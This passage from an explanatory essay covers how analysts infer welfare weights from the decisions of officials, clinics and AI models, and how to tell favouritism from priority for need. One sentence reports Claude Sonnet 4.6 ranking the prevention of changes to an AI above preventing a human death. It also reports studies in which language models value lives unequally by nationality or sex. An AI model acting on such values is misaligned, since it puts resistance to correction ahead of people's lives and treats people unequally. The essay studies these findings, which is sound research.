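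Most analysts respond by adding an assumption. The ranking model used for PROGRESA, for instance, assumes that a decision-maker is more likely to choose the better option and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This rules out a planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

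Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, try to learn a decision-maker's errors from tasks where the goal is already known. This method is easier to use on an algorithm than on an official, because we can give an algorithm as many such tasks as we like, but it assumes that the algorithm makes the same kinds of mistakes when we don't know the goal. We can also read an algorithm's code. If the code explicitly ranks patients by predicted gain, that is good evidence of the algorithm's goal, but a large neural network has no such explicit rule for us to read.

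The argument is correct, but it is less of a problem for an audit than for a search for motives. An auditor can report the implied values without settling whether they come from a goal or an error, as in the case of an official's mistaken beliefs.

### Rewards made of what-if outcomes

A reward attached to situations can be hard to interpret and may not include benefits at all. Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, instead define the reward as a weighted sum of predicted outcomes. For each decision, their method uses past records to estimate what would happen to the patient under each possible treatment, given the patient's history. It then searches for the outcome weights under which the doctor's choices score best. An analyst might learn, for example, how much tumour growth a doctor will accept to avoid side effects.

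This is close to the two-step procedure, but without a trial the estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. The method also gives outcome weights, not welfare weights. If a doctor treats each patient separately, doubling a patient's welfare weight doubles the value of every treatment for that patient, so the choice stays the same. We can learn whose welfare counts more only from decisions in which one patient's gain is another's loss.

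Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024) study such decisions in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. They assume that a policymaker judges a policy by a *weighted power mean* of people's utilities. For two people, it is

W = (w₁ × u₁^p + w₂ × u₂^p)^(1/p)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and show how much each person counts. The power *p* shows how much the policymaker cares about inequality. At *p* = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and near *p* = 0 it is a geometric mean. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the worse-off person matters. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that an analyst can learn this function from a manageable number of comparisons between policies, even when some comparisons contain errors.

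Suppose one policy gives Marta a utility of 4 and Piet 9, another gives them 6 each, and the policymaker picks the second. If the policymaker weights them equally, *p* is at most 0, because the geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6. But a policymaker who takes a weighted average would make the same choice if Marta's weight were at least 0.6 (1.5 times Piet's 0.4).

If we swap the two people, so that the unequal policy gives Marta 9 and Piet 4, the policymaker who dislikes inequality still picks the equal policy, while the one who favours Marta switches to the unequal one. But the method requires utilities as inputs, so the analyst must first measure everyone's benefits in comparable units.

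Some algorithms learn from many people's judgments, which raises the question of whose judgments count. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite research showing that pooling this feedback can give minority groups too little weight. They develop a way to calculate how well a model serves each person by that person's own standards, and illustrate it with people's preferences about who should get kidneys and donated food.

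Suppose 60 per cent of the people giving feedback would put younger kidney patients first and 40 per cent would put sicker ones first. A model that always follows the majority gives the 40 per cent no influence whenever the two views conflict. From its decisions, we could infer only that the majority's combined weight was at least half, because 51 per cent and 99 per cent lead to the same decisions. This weight applies to people's opinions about who should get a kidney, not to the benefit a patient gets from receiving one.

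### Exchange rates between lives

We can ask a language model to choose between outcomes, since it has no written objective for dividing scarce goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the model had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question to estimate how often the model picked each outcome.

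They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of picking outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ]

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the bell curve. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country with the same utility as one life in another. One Japanese life has a utility of b(Japan), because ln(1) is zero, so the matching number of American lives is

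N = exp[ (b(Japan) − b(US)) ÷ a(US) ]

For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the researchers estimated an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, after combining the comparison with the same one in reverse. The online magazine Pirate Wires pointed out that the same results put one Nigerian life at about 20 American lives. The magazine was republishing a follow-up that applied a similar method to newer models and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated people roughly equally across race and sex.

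These exchange rates are easy to misread because they depend on *a*, which measures how sensitive the model is to the number of people saved. Suppose the utilities of one Japanese and one American life differ by 0.46, and every spread is 1. The model then picks the Japanese life 63 per cent of the time, which is a mild preference. The exchange rate is exp(0.46), or 1.6, if *a* is 1, but exp(2.3), or 10, if *a* is 0.2. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a mild preference between nationalities in a model that is largely insensitive to the number of people saved.

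### How stable the rates are

Critics soon objected that the question omits what happens to the people in the other option. When one critic reran the experiment and stated that saving one group meant the other would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to 1.

Forcing models to choose can also create preferences. When researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on value questions with the options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, the models chose one of these between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A neutral answer is weak evidence of neutral allocation, though, since developers may have trained the model to avoid taking sides. However,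 leading models showed little of the indecision that people expressed when choosing between transplant patients in a study led by Penn State researchers, which Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?*. The models also prioritised different traits from people.

The values inferred from a model can also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They calculated the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest on average, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one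 death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, compared with none when it was asked the bare question.

These ratios differ from the rates in *Utility Engineering*. They depend on where the researchers set zero, and they can become enormous when the second outcome's utility is close to it. Chance alone would also make the largest of five estimates bigger than the smallest. The changes in ranking don't have these problems, and 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. A weight that an auditor measures with a question without context may therefore not apply when the model is drafting a news article, let alone a hospital waiting list.

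A more basic requirement is that a larger benefit should never make the model less likely to choose an option. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one before. They compared every statement with 30 others, 20 times each, and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder's statements never fell as the statements improved. This held in 59 per cent of cases for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 41 per cent without, and in 80 and 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet both models almost always picked the better of two statements from the same ladder when comparing them directly.

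One small dip is enough to fail the test, but a model whose choices didn't respond to the improvements at all would pass, and Opus 4.6's choices changed little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Even so, an analyst should check that a model responds to benefits in the right direction before inferring a weight from how it trades them. Ajayi and colleagues found that models with reasoning did this much more reliably for life and species than for personal freedom or religion, which is mildly encouraging for questions about saving lives.

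### Weight or assumed benefit

Even a stable exchange rate would not be a welfare weight, because the model's answers may depend on assumptions about how much being saved is worth to each person, which isn't given in the prompt. The answers may also depend on what the rescue suggests about the rest of the world. News that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is good, but the same news from the United States may be a sign of an outbreak, so a person who valued both lives equally could reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria.

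Some assumptions about benefit fit the results better than others. If GPT-4o's answers reflected how many years of life each rescue would save, Nigerians should rank below Americans, who live much longer on average. Instead, they ranked far above Americans. Other assumptions could produce that ranking, for instance that more relatives depend on the income of a person in a poor country. The exchange rate alone doesn't show whether the ranking comes from such an assumption or from a higher weight on Nigerians.

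The same ambiguity affects other measures. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the dollar values that models put on people's time in different countries with those countries' GDP. The paper acknowledges that a 60-minute delay may be less inconvenient where people are used to delays. An extra dollar also usually does more for a poorer person. A lower dollar figure for a poorer country could therefore be a sensible estimate of what people there would accept for waiting, rather than a sign that the model gives them less weight.

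Researchers can also infer a model's preferences without asking for them. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to estimate a quantity and tells them that the researchers will donate to one charity if the estimate is above a threshold and to another if it is below. It then swaps the charities. If the estimates shift towards whichever side of the threshold benefits a particular charity, the model's answers favour that charity. The paper tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This design reduces the problem of rehearsed answers about treating everyone equally, but a model could still favour a charity because a dollar does more good there.

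### Stating the benefits and swapping the identities

To measure a welfare weight, we have to specify in the prompt how much each person would benefit. For example, we could tell a model that a clinic has one place and that two patients of the same age, one Japanese and one American, are in equally severe pain. Each would gain 4 pain-free days a month if treated, and whoever misses out would get no other treatment. We would then swap the nationalities and leave everything else unchanged.

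If the model picks the first of two patients 70 per cent of the time when that patient is Japanese and the other is American, and 50 per cent when the order is swapped, it picks the first patient 60 per cent of the time on average. Being listed first therefore adds 10 percentage points to an even chance, and being Japanese adds another 10. If we had always listed the Japanese patient first, we would have attributed all 20 points to nationality.

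We turn this preference into a weight by varying the benefits. Suppose there is no base value and the model is indifferent between a gain of 5 days for the American patient and 4 days for the Japanese patient. The Japanese patient's weight is then 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 times the American's. Repeating the test with larger gains shows whether there is a base value. Offering a lottery as a third option shows whether the model would rather not choose.

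We can then ask the same questions without stating the benefits. If the rate is 6 without them and 1.25 with them, a factor of 4.8 (6 ÷ 1.25) comes from assumptions about benefit or from the vagueness of the question. This works only if the model uses the stated figures, so it helps to ask it afterwards to estimate each patient's gain.

According to Life.ru's *Её жизнь дороже?* (2026), a Russian news report, Edoardo Bolzoni and Valerio Capraro tested ten models from nine developers on whether to sacrifice one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT agreed when the person was a man and refused when it was a woman. The benefit to the world was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. GPT may give more weight to women's lives, or its developers may have trained it to be especially careful with descriptions of violence against women.

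Varying the stakes would help tell these apart. If the model sacrifices a woman once enough lives depend on it, we can calculate a weight. If it refuses however many lives are at stake, it is probably following a rule, and no finite weight describes its choices. The researchers should also test the same choice in the task the model will perform, such as ordering a clinic's waiting list, because a weight from a questionnaire may not apply there.

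## Deciding whether a high weight is general priority or favouritism

A group can have a higher welfare weight even if the decision-maker doesn't favour it. Its members may be poorer, so money does more for them, or they may be in greater need, and the decision-maker may put anyone in need first. An analyst can look for favouritism by accounting for these other explanations in turn, starting with the one that requires the least data.

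### Diminishing returns to money

Suppose a city gives cash grants in two districts, and its choices imply that a peso for a household in Hillside counts twice as much as a peso for one in Riverside. The Hillside household lives on 100 pesos a day and the Riverside household on 200. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, 10 extra pesos do about twice as much good in Hillside. The weight of 2 on money is therefore consistent with valuing both households' wellbeing equally.

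The correction depends on how fast the value of an extra peso falls as income rises. If an extra peso is worth (income)^(−ρ), the logarithmic case is ρ = 1. Suppose the weight on Hillside's pesos were 3 instead of 2. The table shows how much of that weight would remain after the correction.

| ρ | Value of a peso in Hillside, relative to Riverside | Remaining weight on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
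| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |

At ρ = 2 the city would be favouring Riverside. An analyst without a good estimate of ρ should report the range.

Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, makes the same correction when comparing age groups. He divides the social value of one more unit of resources by its private value, which is how much the recipient gains. One of his examples has an old person and two young people of the same age.

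| Person | Social value of a unit | Private value of a unit | Weight on private value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Young, gains a lot | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Young, gains little | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Compared with the young person who gains a lot, the old person has a lower weight on resources but a higher weight on private value. Both results reverse when the comparison is with the young person who gains little. Whether this planner favours the young therefore depends on which young people we consider and which unit we use.

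Diminishing returns are harder to separate from priority for the worse off. A weight of 4 on the pesos of someone with half the income could mean that ρ is 2 and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. It could also mean that ρ is 1 and the planner doubles the weight on the poorer person's wellbeing.

An auditor looking for favouritism doesn't have to choose between the two explanations, because both apply to anyone with that income. Under either one, a Hillside household and a Riverside household that each live on 100 pesos and are otherwise alike should have equal weights. If Hillside still has the higher weight, something else is responsible.

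### Measured need

Suppose the back-pain clinic serves the same two districts, and its decisions imply that a pain-free day counts 1.4 times as much for a Hillside patient as for a Riverside one. Three-quarters of Hillside's patients and a quarter of Riverside's are in severe pain, and the rest are in moderate pain. The clinic would produce this result if it ignored districts and gave severe cases a weight of 2 and moderate cases a weight of 1. The average weight would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 in Hillside and 1.25 in Riverside, and 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4.

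An analyst can check this by letting the weights depend on severity as well as district. If severity explains the whole gap, the weight on Hillside falls to 1. If the weight falls only to 1.2, severity explains part of the gap and the rest remains unexplained.

The measure of need should come from someone other than the people whose decisions are in question. A head nurse who wants to help her sister-in-law can record moderate pain as severe, and adjusting for recorded severity would then hide the favouritism. An outside doctor's assessment is safer, and so are answers that patients gave before they knew how the clinic would use them.

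The groups also need to overlap. If every Hillside patient were in severe pain and every Riverside patient in moderate pain, no amount of data could separate the weight on the district from the weight on severity. Buhai treats comparisons between similar people as links in a network. If A's weight is 1.5 times B's and B's is 1.2 times C's, every other chain of comparisons from A to C must also give 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, or no single set of weights fits. If no chain connects two parts of the network, their relative weights are unknown.

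An assumption about how the unconnected parts relate can change which group appears favoured. In an economy that Buhai simulated, every comparison between closely matched people favoured the younger one. But when he compared people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 at the same current earnings, the older group came out ahead under one such assumption, while the younger group came out ahead within the largest connected part that included both. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting a group weight only for the kinds of people found in both groups.

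### Hidden need

Records never capture all of a person's hardship. Suppose the clinic gives extra weight to patients who live alone, because nobody can help them on bad days, but the analyst's data do not show who lives alone. If living alone is more common in Hillside than elsewhere, the analyst will find extra weight on Hillside patients that actually comes from the weight on living alone.

An analyst who cannot measure the hardship can still ask how large its effect would have to be. Let *h* be the weight on someone with the hidden hardship, relative to someone without it. If it affects 60 per cent of Hillside's patients and 20 per cent of Riverside's, it produces a gap between the districts of roughly

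(0.4 + 0.6 × h) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × h)

For living alone to explain a weight of 1.5 on Hillside, *h* would have to be about 2.7. The clinic gives severe pain a weight of 2, so living alone would have to matter more to the staff than severe pain does. That is hard to believe, so the analyst could reasonably conclude that living alone explains only part of the gap. If *h* were 1.5, for example, living alone would explain a weight of about 1.2.

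A decision-maker may also use the group as a sign of hardship. Staff who cannot visit patients at home may assume that people from Hillside have less help. This assumption benefits a Hillside patient with a large family at the expense of a Riverside patient who lives alone, even though staff don't value Hillside's patients more for being from Hillside. We can test this explanation by telling staff whether some of the patients live alone. If the weight on Hillside shrinks for those patients, staff were using the district as a stand-in for how much help a patient has.

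The opposite error is to mistake favouritism for concern about need. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy. An analyst who leaves race out of the weights may conclude that the policy gives priority to a certain income level, only because that level is common in the favoured race. They therefore advise including both the traits a policy ought to consider and any traits that raise a suspicion of bias. But when race and income are closely related, the estimates for both become imprecise, and it may then be impossible to tell from the data whether the policy reflects concern for the poor or favouritism towards a race.

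### The swap test

Suppose two patients, one from each district, have the same pain and the same expected benefit. If the clinic reverses their order when their districts are exchanged on its forms, it is giving weight to the district itself.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn individuals' interests into a collective ranking, has a formal version of this test. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define it as the *anonymity* axiom. Let u(x, i) be the utility of person *i* in outcome *x*, and let σ be any reshuffling of the people. If

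u⁰(x, i) = u¹(x, σ(i)) for every person and every outcome,

then the collective ranking of outcomes must be the same under u⁰ and u¹. Only the list of utility levels in each outcome may matter, and the names attached to them may not.

Suppose the clinic has one place, and utility is the number of pain-free days a month.

| | Marta gets the place | Piet gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Marta 16, Piet 10 | Marta 12, Piet 15 |
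| Names exchanged | Marta 10, Piet 16 | Marta 15, Piet 12 |

(In the second row, each column keeps its original pair of numbers, regardless of who would now get the place.) With equal weights, the totals are 26 and 27 in both rows, so the second column is better in both. If Marta's days count 1.5 times as much, the first column is better in the first row, 34 to 33, but the second column is better in the second row, 34.5 to 31. Changing the names changes the ranking, so this clinic violates anonymity.

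Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, think the standard axiom is too strong because it exchanges people's utilities but not their other traits. A trait such as being hardworking may seem to deserve special consideration, so they prefer exchanging the traits along with the utilities.

But if the exchange moves every trait, the test is too easy to pass. A clinic that puts the head nurse's relatives first would pass, because being a relative would move too. If no traits move, a clinic that gives priority to anyone injured at work would fail, even though it treats everyone with such an injury alike. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which traits belong to a person's claim and which belong to the identity under test. At the clinic, pain and waiting time would probably move with the patient's claim, while district and family ties would not. People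 who disagree about which traits should move will disagree about the result, and more data won't resolve that disagreement.

With a written rule, researchers can change the patient's district, along with entries such as the postcode that reveal it, and recalculate the score. They can show officials pairs of invented files that differ only in district, and they can make the same change in a language model's prompt. For past decisions, the nearest substitute is to find real pairs of patients, one from Hillside and one from elsewhere, who match on need and benefit. If the Hillside patient came first in 130 of 200 such pairs, chance would be a poor explanation, since an impartial clinic would usually put the Hillside patient first in 86 to 114 of them.

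Such a count does not give a weight. To find one, the analyst can check how much more the Riverside patient must stand to gain for the two districts to come first equally often, as in the test of language models with stated benefits. A similar comparison, between households that were alike, measured the advantage that Malawian chiefs gave their relatives. As in Malawi, the result is only as reliable as the record of need used to match the pairs.

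### Whether gains can be compared between people

We can call two benefits "equal" only if a unit of wellbeing means the same for Marta as for Piet. If we measured Piet's wellbeing on a scale with numbers twice as large, his welfare weight would halve and every decision would stay the same. Rescaling both people's wellbeing by the same factor is harmless because, as Buhai notes, it leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The ratio is meaningful only if we fix how units on the two scales compare.

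Refusing to compare people's utilities can force a rule to favour one person. d'Aspremont and Gevers show this by restating a theorem of Kenneth Arrow's. They assume that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. If no comparisons between people are allowed, any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator.

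Utilitarians need to compare how much people gain, but not how well off they are. *Leximin*, a rule that puts the worst-off person first and moves up to the next only to break ties, requires comparing how well off people are instead. An auditor who estimates a weight on benefits and then adjusts it for need relies on both kinds of comparison.

The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that no evidence could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same amount of money. Robbins (1932) attacked the argument that taking from the rich to give to the poor must increase total satisfaction because an extra pound matters less to someone who has more pounds. He accepted that an extra pound matters less to a person as their own income rises, but not that it matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people,"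 he wrote. If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we could call the claim hateful but could not refute it.

For an auditor, the caste example raises the original identification problem again. A trial can measure pain-free days but not how much a day is worth to the person who has it. A decision-maker who counts one group's days ten times as much could therefore claim to weigh everyone equally and say that people in that group feel more.

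Robbins did not think we should stop treating people as equally capable of satisfaction. He thought we could defend this convention on grounds of convenience or ethics, but not as a scientific finding. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), he wrote that his differences with another economist on this subject had very slender practical implications.

An auditor can largely respect his objection by stating the result in measured units. The clinic gives up two of Piet's pain-free days to gain one for Marta, and this is true however a day feels to either of them. To call this favouritism, the auditor must also assume that a pain-free day should count the same for both, and should state that assumption openly. A decision-maker is free to reject it, but would then have to argue in public that one group's relief from pain matters more because its members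 feel it more. Few people would accept that argument from a hospital without evidence.

### The debate over Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi tried to derive utilitarianism from the way people rank gambles. Greaves sets out his argument in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. If each person's good and the overall good both follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and a gamble that is better for everyone is better overall, then the overall good is a sum of individuals' *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*. These are numbers chosen so that their averages reproduce each person's ranking of gambles.

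Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure wellbeing. Suppose Marta thinks 9 pain-free days a month for certain would be as good for her as an even chance of 4 or 16. The square roots of 9, 4 and 16 are 3, 2 and 4, and 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, so her utility on this scale is the square root of her pain-free days. Going from 4 days to 9 then adds as much utility as going from 9 to 16. Sen could reply that going from 9 to 16 might still add more wellbeing, and that Marta might just be cautious about risk.

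Suppose the clinic treats raising one patient from 4 days to 9 as exactly as valuable as raising another from 9 to 16. On Harsanyi's scale, the clinic is utilitarian and recognises diminishing returns. If each day adds the same wellbeing, the clinic is giving priority to the worse off, since it values a gain of 5 days as highly as a gain of 7. Greaves argues that words such as "wellbeing" were never precise enough to settle which scale is correct, so the dispute is about words. If she is right, there may sometimes be no exact line between diminishing returns and priority. We can still look for favouritism, because on either scale the clinic would make the same choice whichever patients had those numbers of days.

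A further objection, which matters more to an auditor, is that Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights on people's wellbeing. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, describes Harsanyi's results as leading to "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves accepts this criticism. To get equal weights, we have to add a common scale and an assumption such as anonymity. An auditor who knew exactly how Marta and Piet rank gambles therefore couldn't tell from that alone what counts as treating them equally.

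According to Greaves, most writers on the theorem side with Sen and Weymark. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it much further, and that those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) also concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of the theory that two of Harsanyi's defenders pointed out, though it did not persuade him.

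### Policies with no single author

A weight that passes all these checks may still not reflect anyone's values. Suppose the clinic's staff weigh all patients equally and admit anyone who would gain at least 5 days, but a law reserves ten places for Hillside. To fill them, the clinic has to admit a patient who would gain only 3 days. With no base value, the implied weight on Hillside is 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7, although the staff's own weight is 1. The higher weight might reflect the legislators' values, but they may have wanted the quota for other reasons, such as winning a close vote on the clinic's budget. To learn about the staff's values, the analyst should compare only patients whom the clinic was free to rank either way, such as those competing for places outside the quota.

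Even equal weights can arise without anyone intending them. *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* (Bierbrauer and Boyer, 2015) models two politicians who care only about their share of the vote and can promise favours to some voters. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, they propose policies that maximise total surplus, the sum of everyone's gains in money minus the costs. Competition for votes produces these policies, but an analyst would infer from them that a dollar counts equally for everyone. There is even a surplus-maximising policy that would win a majority vote against any policy designed to maximise welfare.

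Politicians may also want to hide whom they are helping. In *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995), citizens can see both a project and any direct payment to an interest group. They do not know whether the project is necessary, or whether the politician proposing it wants to do what is best for society or to reward the group. A direct payment would reveal the politician's motive, so one who wants to reward the group may prefer an unnecessary project, which costs society more but looks like something an honest politician might build.

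Suppose a dam costs taxpayers 10 million and earns its builders a profit of 6 million. The dam is worth 12 million to the public if the valley needs it, but only 2 million if not. If the valley doesn't need it, the public loses 8 million while the builders gain 6 million. An analyst who compares the dam only with doing nothing would infer that the government values a dollar for the builders at least 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3 times as much as a dollar for the public. But the government could have paid the builders 6 million in cash, which would have left them just as well off and the public 2 million better off. No positive weights on the two groups can explain choosing the dam over the cash, though a politician's wish to stay in office can.

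The existence of a cheaper way to help the same group is therefore a warning sign of favouritism, but not proof, because an honest politician might have had good reason to expect the valley to need the dam. Forecasts made before the decision would help tell favouritism from an honest mistake. Records of many projects would also help, since honest mistakes should not benefit the same builders every time.

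The weight in a bargained or constrained policy is usually better attributed to the policy than to a person. An auditor who wants the weight changed needs to know who can change it. If the law sets the quota, for example, complaining to the nurses won't change it.

### When a group weight is defensible

Showing that a policy favours a group does not show that the policy is wrong. The main arguments for such policies are based on past wrongs and special obligations.

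Suppose the clinic once injured some of its patients through careless treatment and now puts them first. This is still general priority, because anyone with the same injury would get the extra weight. Extra weight for people who had a poor start in life is a related case, and Saez and Stantcheva include equality of opportunity among the views that welfare weights can express. It is harder to classify a clinic that neglected Hillside for years and now gives extra weight to everyone who lives there, because some residents arrived after the neglect ended and some victims have moved to Riverside. A defender can argue that the district is the best guide available, since tracing each victim would be slow and humiliating. That argument is reasonable when most residents suffered from the neglect, but poor when the clinic's own files list the victims.

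Blackorby and colleagues show that letting the past matter in itself can conflict with one of their axioms, *Pareto indifference*, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Suppose Marta has 10 pain-free days and Piet has 6, and the clinic doubles the weight of whichever of them it once injured. The weighted total is 26 if it injured Marta and 22 if it injured Piet, although each of them is equally well off in both cases. Someone who accepts double weight for the injured must therefore give up the axiom or refuse to compare worlds with different histories. Blackorby and colleagues would keep the axiom, because without it we risk recommending changes that benefit nobody. Someone who believes in redress can reply that making up for a past injury is worthwhile in itself.

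A higher welfare weight may also be the wrong way to compensate patients for a past wrong. A weight of 1.5 counts a 2-day gain as 3 days and an 8-day gain as 12, so one patient gets one extra day of credit and the other gets four. If the clinic wronged them equally, it would make more sense to give both the same number of extra points.

Special obligations arise from a relationship. If Hillside's residents paid for the clinic through a local fund, many people would accept that it owes them something it does not owe Riverside. Critics answer that a pain-free day is worth as much in Riverside, and that such arrangements reward whoever could afford to set them up. We can test the defence by asking whether Hillside's residents would accept being turned away by a clinic that Riverside had paid for. If they would, they are being consistent, but two rich districts could easily agree on this rule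 at the expense of a third that has no clinic.

The head nurse cannot use the same defence. She has a special obligation to her sister-in-law, but the places on the course are not hers to give, and her post requires her to set family ties aside. Similarly, officials cannot defend giving a group extra weight in return for votes or bribes, or because they despise its rivals, because they would be using a public good for private ends.

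Utilitarians and prioritarians reject giving any weight to a group as such, although they can accept some policies that appear to give it. For example, extra places for Hillside might persuade people who distrust the clinic to seek treatment earlier. The analyst failed to measure this benefit, and the weight on Hillside should fall once V includes it.

Public support is relevant to whether a high weight is favouritism, but it does not settle the question, because a majority can also vote extra weight for itself. Mexican residents, for instance, said they would give indigenous households slightly more weight than others, which is a reason for a democratic government to consider doing so.

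The size of the weight needs its own justification. Years of neglect might justify counting Hillside's gains 1.2 times as much, but not ten times. A weight based on redress should also end once the clinic has made up for the neglect. If Hillside's patients got priority because they used to wait twice as long as everyone else, the clinic should be able to say how short their wait must become before the priority stops.
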